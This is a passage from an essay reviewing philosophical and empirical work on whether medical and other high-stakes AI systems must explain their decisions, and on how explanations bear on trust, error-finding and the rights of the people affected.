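Positions vary within each side. In ten of the 27 works, the need for explanation depends on context, such as the risk to the patient, the quality of existing care or the lack of any alternative. The other 17 hold that explanations are not required in any context, and many of these ask for statistical validation and openness about a system's risks and limits. The opposing side also has 17 works, and only three of them insist on interpretable models. The rest would accept post-hoc explanations, which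 Babic and colleagues warn against.

Those who favour requiring explanations have several answers to the double-standard argument. Some say the evidence for an AI system's performance is more likely to be confounded than the evidence for a drug, meaning that a hidden factor may account for the good results. Others say clinicians, unlike opaque systems, can at least give some useful information about how they reached a decision.

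The count shows that people who write about the ethics of medical AI disagree about a general explainability requirement. It cannot show who is right, and the sample has gaps. Freyer and colleagues left out empirical studies, work that was not specific to healthcare, and papers that discuss explainability without taking a position on whether to require it. They also used single screening, which can miss up to 13% of relevant studies. They suggest that research comparing how opaque clinicians and AI systems are might settle part of the dispute.

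## The view that high-stakes decisions must be explained

People who want high-stakes decisions explained give two kinds of reasons. One is that they expect better outcomes, for example that patients will do better if clinicians can see why a system gave its output. The other is that a hospital, employer or government owes an explanation to the people it makes decisions about, whether or not the explanation changes any outcome. Evidence can defeat only the first kind. If trials showed that patients did best under unexplained systems, someone who cared only about results would have to accept those systems, but someone who thought patients had a right to an explanation would not.

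Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether explainability is necessary, and no trend over time. They object that many arguments for explanations confuse using unexplained AI with letting the AI decide, or assume that a clinician who consults it consults nothing else. This objection is fair, since the clinician in the X-ray case also has the patient's temperature, the blood tests and the film itself.

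### A person stands between the system and the patient

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, as London and the computational reliabilists seem to assume. The philosopher John Rawls had a similar idea, "imperfect procedural justice", in which a procedure such as a criminal trial is just if it reaches the right result often enough. But in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the relevant measure is how often that person is right after seeing the AI system's output.

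Suppose a radiologist working alone is right about 850 of 1,000 films, and a program is right about 900. Both are right about 780 films and wrong about 30. Their answers differ on the other 190, where the program is right 120 times and the radiologist 70 times. A radiologist who accepts the program's answer in one disagreement out of five, without being able to tell which answer is right, gets 860 films right (780 + 24 + 56), so gains little from a clearly better program. One who accepts the program's answer mostly when it is wrong does worse than when working alone. One who follows the program in 100 of the 120 cases where it is right, and overrules it in 60 of the 70 where it is wrong, gets 940 right, which is better than either alone.

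Arithmetic alone is enough to show that a system's accuracy may not benefit the patient. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, and the experiments Buijsman cites show people both ignoring good advice and following bad advice. The last step, that explanations would help people tell good advice from bad, is also empirical and is the weakest. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanations have made little difference, but notes that people who saw them were no better at predicting what the system would do. The explanations apparently hadn't given them any understanding, so the experiments don't show what understanding would achieve. That seems right, but this step is then largely a prediction about explanations that nobody can yet give for most opaque systems.

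Some of the gap between accuracy and outcomes also has nothing to do with explanation. Blackman and Veerapen cite a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that did better than specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, it was unable to grade many images because the lighting was poor. The hospital could have solved that problem with better lighting, but not with a heat map explaining the program's output.

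Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, add that clinicians can learn from a system they understand. In their example, a doctor plans one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, finds a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes the plan. With an opaque model, she could only have accepted or rejected the recommendation. They also cite research on cardiac arrest in which a model linked creatinine, a marker of kidney function, to how patients fared on a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. The finding led to a new score for choosing which patients to treat with the machine. They see such benefits only as a reason to prefer transparent systems, and accept that greater accuracy could outweigh it.

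### Finding and correcting mistakes

Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine*, adapts a well-known case in which a model estimates pneumonia patients' risk of dying to help a hospital decide whom to admit. The model has learned that patients with asthma are at lower risk, because those in its training data had received intensive care that lowered their risk. If the hospital sent asthma patients home as "low-risk", it would withhold the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive.

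This may be the best argument that explanations improve outcomes, because ordinary validation could miss the fault. If the developers tested the model on more records from the same hospitals, its predictions about asthma would be correct. A trial in which the model guided admissions could reveal the problem, but it would harm some patients. A doctor who could read the model's rules would notice the problem immediately. Adams adds that correcting the asthma rule would leave any other unnoticed flaws in place.

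Adams uses the case to defend a proposal by Luciano Floridi and colleagues to add "explicability" to the four usual principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. Explicability enables the others, since people who do not understand a system can hardly tell whom it harms or hold anyone responsible. Critics reply that something that matters only because it serves the other four is not a separate principle. Whether explicability is called a principle seems to make little difference. Either way, it matters in a given case only as much as it serves the other four, and researchers can test whether it prevents harm.

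People affected by a decision can also find mistakes. According to Buijsman, a decision may go wrong because of faulty data, missing information or bad reasoning. Someone who can see the data can correct the first two, but someone who accepts the facts and disputes the conclusion needs to know how the decision-maker reached it. Investigators need to know this too after an error. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, anyone could guess why, but many errors are subtler. Buijsman admits that hoping to repair such errors precisely may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can do little to a trained system except retrain it. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system gave better results despite these problems, there would be no outcome-based argument against it.

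### Planning, contesting and legitimate power

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate its teachers, in an effort to improve its schools. Some teachers lost their jobs because of their scores and could not find anyone to explain why. They would seem to have a complaint even if the model had been accurate. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that institutions owe people explanations because people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. This interest matters most when institutions have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them.

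Vredenburgh holds that an interest grounds a right only if it is important and under threat, the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and the burden on others is tolerable. One alternative to explaining a decision is to give people only evidence that something went wrong. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs and learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no such help and could not tell from a score alone that they had grounds to complain, so they need to know the rule and the reasons for it.

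On this view, decision-makers owe people a high-level account of the rules, the normative reasons for those rules, and information about how to meet them, but need not reveal their own motivating reasons. The Australian government's algorithm for detecting welfare overpayments spread each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights, so people with seasonal work received mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing how the algorithm had processed their own case. Vredenburgh would also provide free experts, much as welfare offices assign caseworkers. When the stakes are high and a procedure distributes harms or entitlements, the right to explanation rules it out if it is opaque and gives people no chance to understand how to comply.

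Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, uses an imaginary system, GOV-1, to isolate the effect of opacity on planning. GOV-1 selects candidates for government jobs. It is fair and more reliable than any alternative, and rejected candidates can have someone else review their applications. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to study for higher grades or go abroad on an exchange, and so has less control over their own life. Knowing which changes in the input reliably change the result would be enough to solve this problem, even if the system's inner workings remained unknown.

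Vaassen accepts that this knowledge has drawbacks. If students learn that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, they will join just for the credit, and membership will no longer indicate much about their skills. People who can afford the favoured activities will also benefit most.

The argument from planning applies less to diagnosis than to jobs or loans. Patients cannot change their lungs to suit a program that reads X-rays, and they would not want a favourable reading that was wrong. The argument is stronger when a hospital rations treatment, because patients can then try to meet the criteria or dispute them.

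Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* considers duties to the public as well as to the person affected. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return, and thinks AI concentrates it. COMPAS, for instance, is a secret algorithm that informs US decisions about whom to detain before trial. The head of the company behind it could affect these decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different measure of fairness.

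According to Lazar, good results are not usually enough to justify such power. Those who hold it must also follow fair procedures and have the community's authorisation. If a state met all these conditions but its citizens had no way of finding out, they could not hold it to account, and Lazar thinks they would not stand in a relation of equality to it. Reasonably competent members of the community must therefore be able to tell whether those in power are using it legitimately, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions.

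An institution could meet much of this demand without explaining any single output. Buijsman describes transparency schemes that disclose a system's goals, what it optimises, its error rates and biases, and how well human oversight works. These schemes let people object to the system as a whole, but they are little help to someone who thinks the system is acceptable but made a mistake in their case.

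### Shared medical decisions

In medicine, the argument often rests on shared decision-making, in which the clinician and patient deliberate together and the patient's values help settle the choice. Holm uses this to defend the Explanation View, according to which a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output only if they have a post-hoc explanation of why the system produced it. According to the Validation View, validation is sufficient. The two views cannot both be true, but they can both be false, because validation may be insufficient and what is missing may be something other than an explanation of the output.

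Holm borrows an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it predicts better results from this operation than from the alternatives. Holm thinks this gives the two of them too little to deliberate about. He limits the claim to decisions that clinicians and patients ought to share, and allows that validation may be enough for other decisions.

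Holm also argues that no output, however accurate, is enough to determine what a clinician should do, because the choice also depends on what the patient values, such as an activity that the treatment would end. This is correct, but it does not support the Explanation View, since an explained output would not contain the patient's values either. It does imply that someone has to reason from the output to a decision.

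The breast cancer example is more difficult because a recommendation, unlike a diagnosis, contains a judgement about what matters. Suppose the system ranks operations by ten-year survival alone, and predicts that 91% of women like this patient will survive if surgeons remove both breasts and 90% if they remove only the tumour. Many women would choose the smaller operation. To see that the ranking does not reflect her priorities, such a patient needs to know what the system maximises and the two survival figures. She does not need to know which features of her scan produced the figures, although she might if she had grounds to doubt them.

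### Public reason

Adams mentions that Jocelyn Maclure bases the need for explainability on Rawls's idea of public reason. Roughly, people whose decisions affect others' vital interests must justify those decisions with reasons that the people affected could not reasonably reject. Maclure accepts that the reasoning of individual judges and doctors is often obscure, but holds that courts, appeals and professional review compensate for this, and that opaque AI has no comparable safeguards. Maclure concludes that organisations should have a legal duty to show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

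Da Silva replies that the argument fails on either of two readings. If public reason requires people to know how a medical tool works, medicine has never satisfied it, as lithium shows. If it requires good reasons for permitting the tool, existing institutions can supply them. Ethics boards oversee trials, regulators review safety and effectiveness, public insurers decide what to fund, and professional standards govern use. Da Silva wants these institutions to be stronger, especially where systems keep learning after approval, but they can give reasons that the public can examine without explaining individual outputs.

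Da Silva imagines a tool that performs well across diverse populations and continues to do so in use, but whose results look odd when analysts estimate which inputs mattered. Da Silva would investigate further but leave the tool on the market. The asthma rule also looked odd, and in that case the oddity revealed a lethal fault. But Da Silva's tool has improved the health of patients whose care it guided, whereas the asthma model had only predicted outcomes for patients doctors were already treating. Da Silva's verdict therefore seems right, but only for tools with evidence of such improvement.

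The reply succeeds in explaining why a society may permit a system, but it is less useful to a patient whom that system has ranked low for a scarce treatment. The patient can read the regulator's reasons for approving the system and still not know what to dispute. Da Silva mainly defends lower-risk opaque systems, for which this problem is less serious. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further and deny that there is such a right in most cases, including for specific bureaucratic decisions.

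### Explaining the system, the output or the decision

These arguments call for explanations of different things. The public needs an account of the system and how an institution uses it. A clinician deciding whether to believe an AI diagnosis of pneumonia wants the output explained, while a patient about to start treatment mainly wants the decision to treat explained.

In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), Ploug and Holm (Søren Holm, not the Sune Holm who defends the Explanation View) list questions that patients might reasonably ask. A patient might want to know why the doctor suspects this disease, why the doctor followed the AI's advice, or why it isn't the disease that a neighbour with the same symptoms had. The last question is the "rather than" kind that Miller describes, and current methods rarely answer it because most AI systems do not compare possible diagnoses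 as a doctor does.

Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the duty to explain attaches to decisions rather than to the people or machines that make them. In his view, whether a decision needs an explanation depends on its context and the harm it could do. A program that sorts photographs for a hospital newsletter can therefore be opaque, but a refusal of treatment needs an explanation whether a person or a program made it.

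Robbins also objects to requiring explainable AI on the grounds that people can use an explanation to check a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. If they know that, Robbins argues, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using one that learns. This doesn't seem to follow, because a radiologist can recognise a white patch as a good reason to suspect pneumonia without being able to write a rule that finds white patches among pixels.

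Buijsman also focuses on the decision, and proposes that opaque AI may assist with high-stakes decisions if people can explain the final decision without citing the AI. Developers should therefore avoid systems whose output says nearly the same thing as the decision, and three examples show what they might build instead:

- For suspected sepsis, a system proposes hypotheses and further tests, and clinicians then explain the diagnosis by the test results.
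- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently, and a flag from either led to further examination.
- At an insurance company, a system approves straightforward claims automatically, and employees assess the rest without its help, so that a person can explain every rejection.

### Flagging regions instead of giving a diagnosis

Suppose a hospital can choose between two opaque X-ray programs, one that outputs "pneumonia" and one that marks regions of the film for a radiologist to examine.

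A clinician who sees nothing on the film but treats the patient because of the diagnostic program's output can explain the decision only by citing the program and its record. When the region-marking program marks the lower right lung, the radiologist looks there, sees a white patch, considers whether it might be fluid from a failing heart, and checks the fever and white-cell count. The radiologist can then explain the decision by citing the patch and the tests, each of which a colleague can check. Nobody has to know why the program marked that region. If the program was responding to the portable machine's marker in the corner, the radiologist will probably find nothing in the marked region.

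But the program still influences the decision when the explanation leaves it out. A radiologist who has learned that unmarked regions are usually clear may only glance at them. If the radiologist then misses a patch in the upper left lung, "I saw nothing there" is true, but it omits that the program drew their attention elsewhere. The hospital can reduce this problem by having the radiologist read the film before seeing the marks.

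The proposal may also reduce accuracy. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the radiologist alone would find 150 of them. The program marks the right region in 180. Of these, the radiologist would have found 140 unaided, can see another 25 once the program points them out, and can see nothing in the other 15. With the program's help, the radiologist finds 175 patients, including 10 whom the program missed. If the hospital also treated every patient whom the program marked, it would treat 190 of the 200. Requiring the hospital to explain treatment without citing the program would therefore leave those 15 patients untreated.

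Whether this is a real loss depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose the program also marks 75 patients who do not have pneumonia and in whom the radiologist again sees nothing. Then only 15 of these 90 patients, or 17%, have the disease. If treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 20%, as in the earlier example where the benefit was four times the harm, they should not be treated based on the program's output alone anyway, so the proposal loses nothing. If a better program wrongly marks only 35, then 15 of 50, or 30%, have the disease. Treating all 50 would do more good than harm on average, so the proposal would give up useful accuracy.

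A CT scan could often recover most of the loss, because it would give the radiologist something to see and cite. But ordering a scan is also a decision, and only the program's mark explains it. The same is true of the screening trial. Buijsman points out that a radiologist looked at every woman's mammogram, but the radiologist did not flag the women whom only the program flagged, and so cannot explain why the hospital called them back. The missing explanation matters less for a scan than for an operation, because a scan is less of a burden and will produce evidence that people can discuss.

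Buijsman treats the lack of an explanation as a strong reason to look for another arrangement, but not as an absolute bar, so the clinician may still treat the fifty patients when there is no scanner or no time. The clinician could tell each of them that nothing is visible on the film, that about three in ten patients with such a mark have pneumonia, and that if they have it, the antibiotic is much more likely to help than to harm them. Although this explanation cites the program, it is a complete and honest account of the clinician's decision. The patient can refuse treatment or dispute whether the figure applies to someone scanned on a portable machine, but cannot dispute the program's reason for marking the film, because nobody knows it.

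## The view that explanations from experts and AI can justify trust

Most patients cannot check a doctor's reasoning even after hearing it. In *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a Cambridge doctoral dissertation, Seger gives the example of a physician who outlines a cancer treatment and explains how she chose the drugs, doses and timings. If she gives enough detail to establish her conclusion, the patient probably lacks the training to see that it does. If she simplifies, the explanation no longer establishes her conclusion. Either way, it is unclear how the explanation gives the patient more reason to believe her than her recommendation alone. Seger raises the same question about people who use AI systems, and thinks that answering it for human experts would at least begin to answer it for AI.

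Patients seem to gain something from a doctor's explanation. Anyone who thinks explanations can justify trust has to say what patients gain and whether an AI system can provide it too.

### Deferring without seeing the evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that people often have good reasons to believe things for which they have no evidence of their own. Hardwig believed that relativity physics is correct but, after struggling with first-year calculus, doubted ever being able to follow the evidence for it. According to Hardwig, a layperson's belief in an expert's claim can be rational even if all of the following are true:

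- The layperson has not carried out the inquiry that would provide evidence for the claim.
- The layperson is not competent to carry it out, and perhaps never could be.
- The layperson cannot assess the merits of the expert's evidence.
- The layperson may not even understand the evidence or how it supports the claim.

A layperson's belief in what an expert says is rational if the layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for it. Usually these are reasons to think that the expert has studied the matter systematically and at length. Hardwig points out that if this were not enough, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

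Explanations do little to justify trust in this account. Hardwig thinks a layperson who asks the right questions may expose a few obvious quacks, but would need to know what doctors know to confirm most suspicions. A patient can ask other physicians about a cardiologist, but then depends on those physicians instead. Patients who read up on their illness and diagnose themselves do even worse, because they replace an informed opinion with an uninformed one.

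### Judging the argument and judging the speaker

Simple deference is impossible when experts disagree. Suppose one cardiologist recommends surgery and another recommends drugs. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between them:

- the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the other's;
- agreement from other experts;
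- assessments of the two experts by people qualified to judge them, including the assessments behind degrees and licences;
- signs of interest or bias;
- the experts' track records.

An explanation belongs to the first kind, and Goldman describes two ways it can help. In direct argumentative justification, the listener gains good grounds for accepting the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. This is difficult for laypeople because many premises are "esoteric", meaning that only someone with the relevant expertise can tell whether they are true. A patient cannot judge a claim about the pressure across a heart valve, for example. Other premises are "exoteric", meaning that laypeople can judge them too, such as the claim that the patient gets breathless on the stairs. Patients can check some claims only later, such as a prediction that their ankles will be less swollen in a week.

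In indirect argumentative justification, the listener judges the speaker by how the speaker handles the argument. Suppose the surgeon offers a rebuttal to every point the other cardiologist makes, while the other cardiologist fails to answer any of the surgeon's. The patient cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but the best explanation of the difference may be that the surgeon knows more. If so, the surgeon is more likely to be right.

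Goldman treats such evidence as inconclusive. Quick, smooth answers may come from mastery of the subject or from practice at debating. A patient who doesn't know the field may also mistake a confident change of subject for a rebuttal. Still, patients can notice when a doctor ignores an objection, contradicts an earlier statement or gets the patient's own history wrong.

This answers part of Seger's puzzle, because an explanation can help a patient judge the doctor even when it does not help them judge the treatment. It is less clear that the same method works for AI. A heat map contains no argument to rebut. A language model can answer objections, but it answers nearly everything quickly and smoothly, so its fluency is not evidence that it has mastered a particular subject.

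### Opaque AI in the role of the expert

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that people could rely on some opaque AI systems as they rely on specialists. The double-standard debate usually compares AI with ordinary people, who are expected to give reasons that most listeners can follow. Ross points out that nobody expects this of specialists. A family that evacuates before a hurricane acts responsibly, even though it relies on meteorologists' reasoning that it doesn't understand. On this view, people want transparency mainly as a sign that a process is trustworthy, and may not need it if they can establish trustworthiness another way.

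Ross combines the last two of Hardwig's conditions and adapts the resulting three to AI. People may consider using an opaque system for a decision that could seriously affect someone's welfare if:

- neither people nor transparent models have performed the task on the scale at which the system will perform it;
- transparent models are not practically capable of performing it;
- nobody can satisfactorily explain the system in the time that the task allows.

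Even then, the benefits of success have to outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of leaving the task undone. Ross notes that many current uses of opaque AI may not meet the first condition. An X-ray program in a well-staffed hospital probably would not meet it, though the same program might in a national screening campaign with very few radiologists.

Hardwig's conditions describe what a layperson does not know, and Ross's describe the lack of a good alternative. A system could meet all three of Ross's conditions and still be wrong half the time, so the evidence that it is trustworthy must come from elsewhere. For human experts, Ross finds this evidence in institutions. Professional bodies certify specialists and can withdraw certification, as when a doctor loses a licence. Independent specialists also regularly reach the same judgement, which gives laypeople a reason to follow the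 majority when a few disagree.

Ross admits that AI lacks the long history that has shown medical licensing to be reliable, and that nobody yet knows which methods of certifying AI systems will work. Ross tentatively suggests measuring a neural network's experience in epochs, or passes through its training data, instead of years. This doesn't seem promising, because a medical student who rereads a textbook a thousand times doesn't gain a record of treating patients. Ross's better suggestion is that developers could build several models with different designs, train them on different data, and check whether they agree. The differences are essential because agreement adds no support when one opinion simply copies another. In Goldman's example, a thousand followers who believe whatever their guru believes add nothing to the guru's own opinion.

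Ross's proposal does not require a system to explain its outputs, so it is close to the view that tested performance is enough to justify trust. Those who think explanations can justify trust need to show that an explanation adds something to a good record.

### When an explanation counts as evidence

The fluent paragraph attached to every pneumonia report provided no evidence that the report was right, because it appeared whether the report was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence an explanation provides when good explanations appear more often with right outputs than with wrong ones. It is the probability of seeing a good explanation if the output is right, divided by the probability of seeing one if the output is wrong. The clinician should multiply the odds that the output is right by this ratio.

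Suppose a system is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, so that a clinician who has seen only the output should think it 80% likely to be right, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that good explanations accompany 90% of the right outputs and 20% of the wrong ones. The clinician will then see a good explanation in 720 cases where the system is right and 40 where it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so a good explanation raises the odds to 18 to 1, or about 95%. The gain shrinks if good explanations accompany more of the wrong outputs:

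| Right outputs with a good explanation | Wrong outputs with a good explanation | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right, given a good explanation | Chance of being right without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 95% | 33% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 80% | 80% |

These percentages depend on who judges the explanation. A specialist who sees through four out of five explanations of wrong outputs is in the first row. A patient who finds nearly every explanation convincing is in the last row and gains nothing from hearing one. Seger's puzzle is therefore right to the extent that the same explanation can be strong evidence for the specialist and no evidence for the patient. But many patients are probably in between. For example, a patient who knows they are allergic to penicillin needs no medical training to spot the mistake when told that a drug is safe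 because they have no allergies.

This account also counts against Hardwig's claim that a layperson's reason for believing an expert is not evidence for what the expert says. Hardwig argues that the case for a diagnosis is no stronger after the patient discovers that the doctor has evidence for it. The medical evidence is indeed no stronger, but the patient now has better grounds for believing the diagnosis, because doctors are more likely to make a diagnosis when it is correct than when it is not. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, also rejects the claim, and holds that people can accept the importance of depending on experts without it. Hardwig allows that the dispute is partly about the meaning of "evidence", and most of Hardwig's other conclusions do not depend on the claim.

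A correct output may also lack a good explanation, even when everyone involved is honest and willing. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explanation as a search. The explainer has a network of *N* concepts, including the one to be explained, and shares *K* of them with the listener. The explainer must find a shared concept and build a path from it to the new one, without knowing in advance which concepts are shared. If every concept is linked to every other, the expected number of attempts is *N*/(*K* + 1). With 100 concepts, that is 50 attempts if one is shared and 10 if nine are. Each failure also lowers the explainer's estimate of how many concepts are shared, so it may be rational to give up even though a suitable one exists.

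In one example from Truong and colleagues, an engineer has to explain a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, to a doctor. The engineer could start from the doctor's familiarity with second opinions, but might not think of this during a short consultation. Truong and colleagues conclude that trust sometimes has to substitute for explanation, but they consider it inferior because people who accept a result on trust cannot easily adapt it to new circumstances or pass it on to others.

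If explanations often fail for such reasons, a missing explanation is only weak evidence that an output is wrong. Suppose that 80% of outputs are right, and that good explanations accompany 30% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. A good explanation then raises the chance that an output is right to 96%, but the lack of one lowers it only to about 75%.

These calculations do not include faithfulness. A faithful explanation does not help distinguish right outputs from wrong ones if the system's steps look the same in both cases, and an unfaithful one may help. For example, a second program might ignore how the first one works, examine the film itself, and produce a convincing explanation only when it finds signs of pneumonia. This would be a second opinion presented as an explanation. An explanation cannot help if it neither reflects what the system did nor draws on other information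 about the case.

### How explanations change listeners' confidence

People treat explanations as evidence about both a claim and the person who makes it. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) reports five online experiments using the same five topics, one of which was how the Black Death ended. On that topic, everyone read the claim that it subsided mostly because of quarantines. Some also read the explanation that people avoided the infected, stayed at home when they could and, if they were rich, fled to the country. All participants then rated their confidence in the claim from 0 to 100%.

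In the first experiment, with 130 participants, explanations raised average confidence from 58.9% to 70%. In the second, each claim was presented as part of a conversation, and the 52 participants also rated the speaker's reliability. Explanations raised confidence from 51% to 61.7% and perceived reliability from 45% to 58.4%. In a statistical analysis, the change in perceived reliability accounted for about 90% of the effect on confidence. Participants might have copied one rating into the other, so each of the 121 participants in the third experiment gave only one. Explanations still raised both ratings.

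Tešić and Hahn then varied the speaker's expertise. In the Black Death conversation, the speaker was either a high-school student working on a project or a senior researcher at an institute for global health. The fourth experiment, with 161 participants, was too small to show whether the effect of explanations depended on expertise, so they repeated it with 959. Explanations raised confidence by 11.25 points for speakers without expertise (from 49% to 60.25%) and by 5.2 points for experts (from 64.8% to 70%), so a layperson who gave an explanation was almost as convincing as an expert who gave none.

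If we read these averages as probabilities, participants treated a layperson's explanations as having a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and an expert's as having a ratio of about 1.3. The expert's ratio is probably lower because listeners assume that an expert has reasons even when they are unstated, so they learn less from hearing them.

The experiments measured how much confidence rose but did not test whether the rise was justified. Tešić and Hahn used only explanations that people in an earlier study had rated as good, and did not compare true claims with false ones. The Black Death explanation describes what quarantine involved but gives no evidence that it stopped the disease. Participants' comments suggested that explanations mattered less when people already knew the subject.

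The effect on perceived reliability is the more worrying one for AI. A 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations made non-experts find them more satisfying. Tešić and Hahn, who discuss the study, suggest that the technical language may have led readers to think the explanation came from an expert. If so, people who read a technical explanation from an AI system may credit the system with expertise it does not have. Goldman's indirect method would then fail for the people who most need it, because they cannot tell relevant technical detail from irrelevant detail.

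### Explanations that do not match the reasoning

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), by Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, starts from a form of the double-standard argument. They reply to critics such as Babic and colleagues that human experts' explanations also often fail to match the process behind their judgements, yet people rely on these explanations in medicine and benefit from doing so.

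Hatherley and colleagues think an inexact explanation can be useful, as idealised scientific models are. A clinician who has seen several approximate explanations may be able to predict how an output would change if the patient were older or had a lower temperature, and so judge how much weight to give the output. They also cite a study in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately when they saw heat maps along with the system's outputs.

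Their third point is that a post-hoc explanation can give clinicians evidence to justify their own decisions, even if it does not justify the system's output. They compare this to a manager who cites lack of money when rejecting a technical upgrade but is really worried about how it would affect the manager's own role. If the organisation cannot afford the upgrade, the lack of money is a good reason to reject it, even though it was not the manager's motive. They concede that such a reason is a poor predictor of what the manager will do, since the manager would still refuse if the money were available.

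This concession limits the defence, because an inaccurate explanation can help justify one decision while making a clinician worse at predicting the program, which explanations were also supposed to help with. Suppose a post-hoc explanation attributes a diagnosis of pneumonia to a high white-cell count, but the program was responding to the marker for the portable machine. The high count is still a good reason to suspect pneumonia in this patient. But a clinician who concludes that the program relies on white-cell counts will mispredict its output when the next patient has a normal count and was scanned on the same machine.

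The comparison with human experts shows that an explanation can be useful without matching the reasoning, but not that AI explanations are useful, which depends on whether they help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues themselves mention a study in which post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. If an explanation is equally reassuring for trained and untrained models, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it provides almost no evidence that a model has been trained.

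Hatherley and colleagues do not think that post-hoc explanations fully solve the problem of opacity. They suggest requiring clinicians to record their own judgement or wait 30 seconds before seeing the system's recommendation, to reduce the risk that they accept explanations too readily. Developers could also combine several explanations instead of showing just one, which may mislead.

### Explaining the institution behind a system

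Someone has to check whether a system's explanations are good, and clinicians need reasons to trust whoever does this. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that clinicians need an "institutional explanation", which describes how an organisation designed a system, what the system is for, how clinicians took part in its development, what the developers did about bias, and how often they will audit it. It explains why people should rely on the system in a particular setting, rather than why the system gave a particular output.

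Theunissen and Browning borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Patients accept a surgeon's consent form because they already trust medicine, with its long training, certification, peer oversight and professional codes. Theunissen and Browning think that heat maps and accuracy figures likewise reassure only clinicians who have grounds to trust the people who produced them.

A doctor can learn from an institutional explanation that a system for detecting skin cancer works from the appearance of the skin, as dermatologists largely do, and that its developers trained it mostly on images of light-skinned people. The training data gives the doctor a reason to be cautious about the system's results for dark-skinned patients, which a heat map on a single image would not. A dermatologist might similarly describe their own training and the patients they know best.

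Theunissen and Browning apply the idea to the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. A list of the most influential features would have put asthma near the top but not shown that these patients had survived because of intensive treatment. Clinicians needed to know that the predictions assumed each patient would receive the usual care for someone with their history. Theunissen and Browning doubt that an interpretable model would have helped any more than an accuracy report. That seems too strong, because seeing asthma counted as a protective factor would at least have prompted doctors to investigate. The institutional explanation would then have told them that the low risk was due to the treatment.

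Such explanations also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a program from Epic, a medical-records company, to predict which patients would rapidly get worse, although nobody had independently tested it. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at the time because the alternatives were also poor. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, and still using it without an independent test was much harder to defend. They therefore want institutional explanations to include a schedule for further audits.

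They also describe a case in which no such explanation was available. A friend of one of them had been through gruelling chemotherapy and had her cancer removed when she was told that a system predicted another round would significantly lower the risk of the cancer returning. The staff pressed her to accept but could not tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, or when it had last been evaluated. She was also weighing how miserable the treatment had been, which the prediction did not take into account. This is one anecdote, but better answers to her questions would have given her something to discuss with a second doctor.

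An institutional explanation mainly affects the starting probability, which was 80% in the earlier example. It can also include data on how often good explanations accompany right and wrong outputs. To measure this, a developer could have clinicians grade explanations for cases with known answers, without telling them which outputs were right. Any justification from the explanations would then depend on testing, as the Validation View implies. But clinicians could also use the results to tell which individual outputs deserve more confidence, which they cannot do with an overall accuracy figure.

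### Whether an explanation justifies less checking

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) deny that explanations give clinicians a reason to trust an AI system in itself. They take trusting something to mean relying on it with little or no monitoring. A physician who double-checks every output may use a system and even believe that it is good, but does not fully trust it. Trust is justified and warranted, in their terms, when the physician monitors the system less because of a justified belief that it is trustworthy, and the system's actual trustworthiness caused that belief. Explainability therefore fosters trust only if it supports such a belief and so reduces monitoring.

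They doubt that it does either. Test results measure how reliable a system is, even if explanations helped engineers improve it. Studying an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is a form of monitoring, so a physician who makes good use of explanations monitors the system more, not less.

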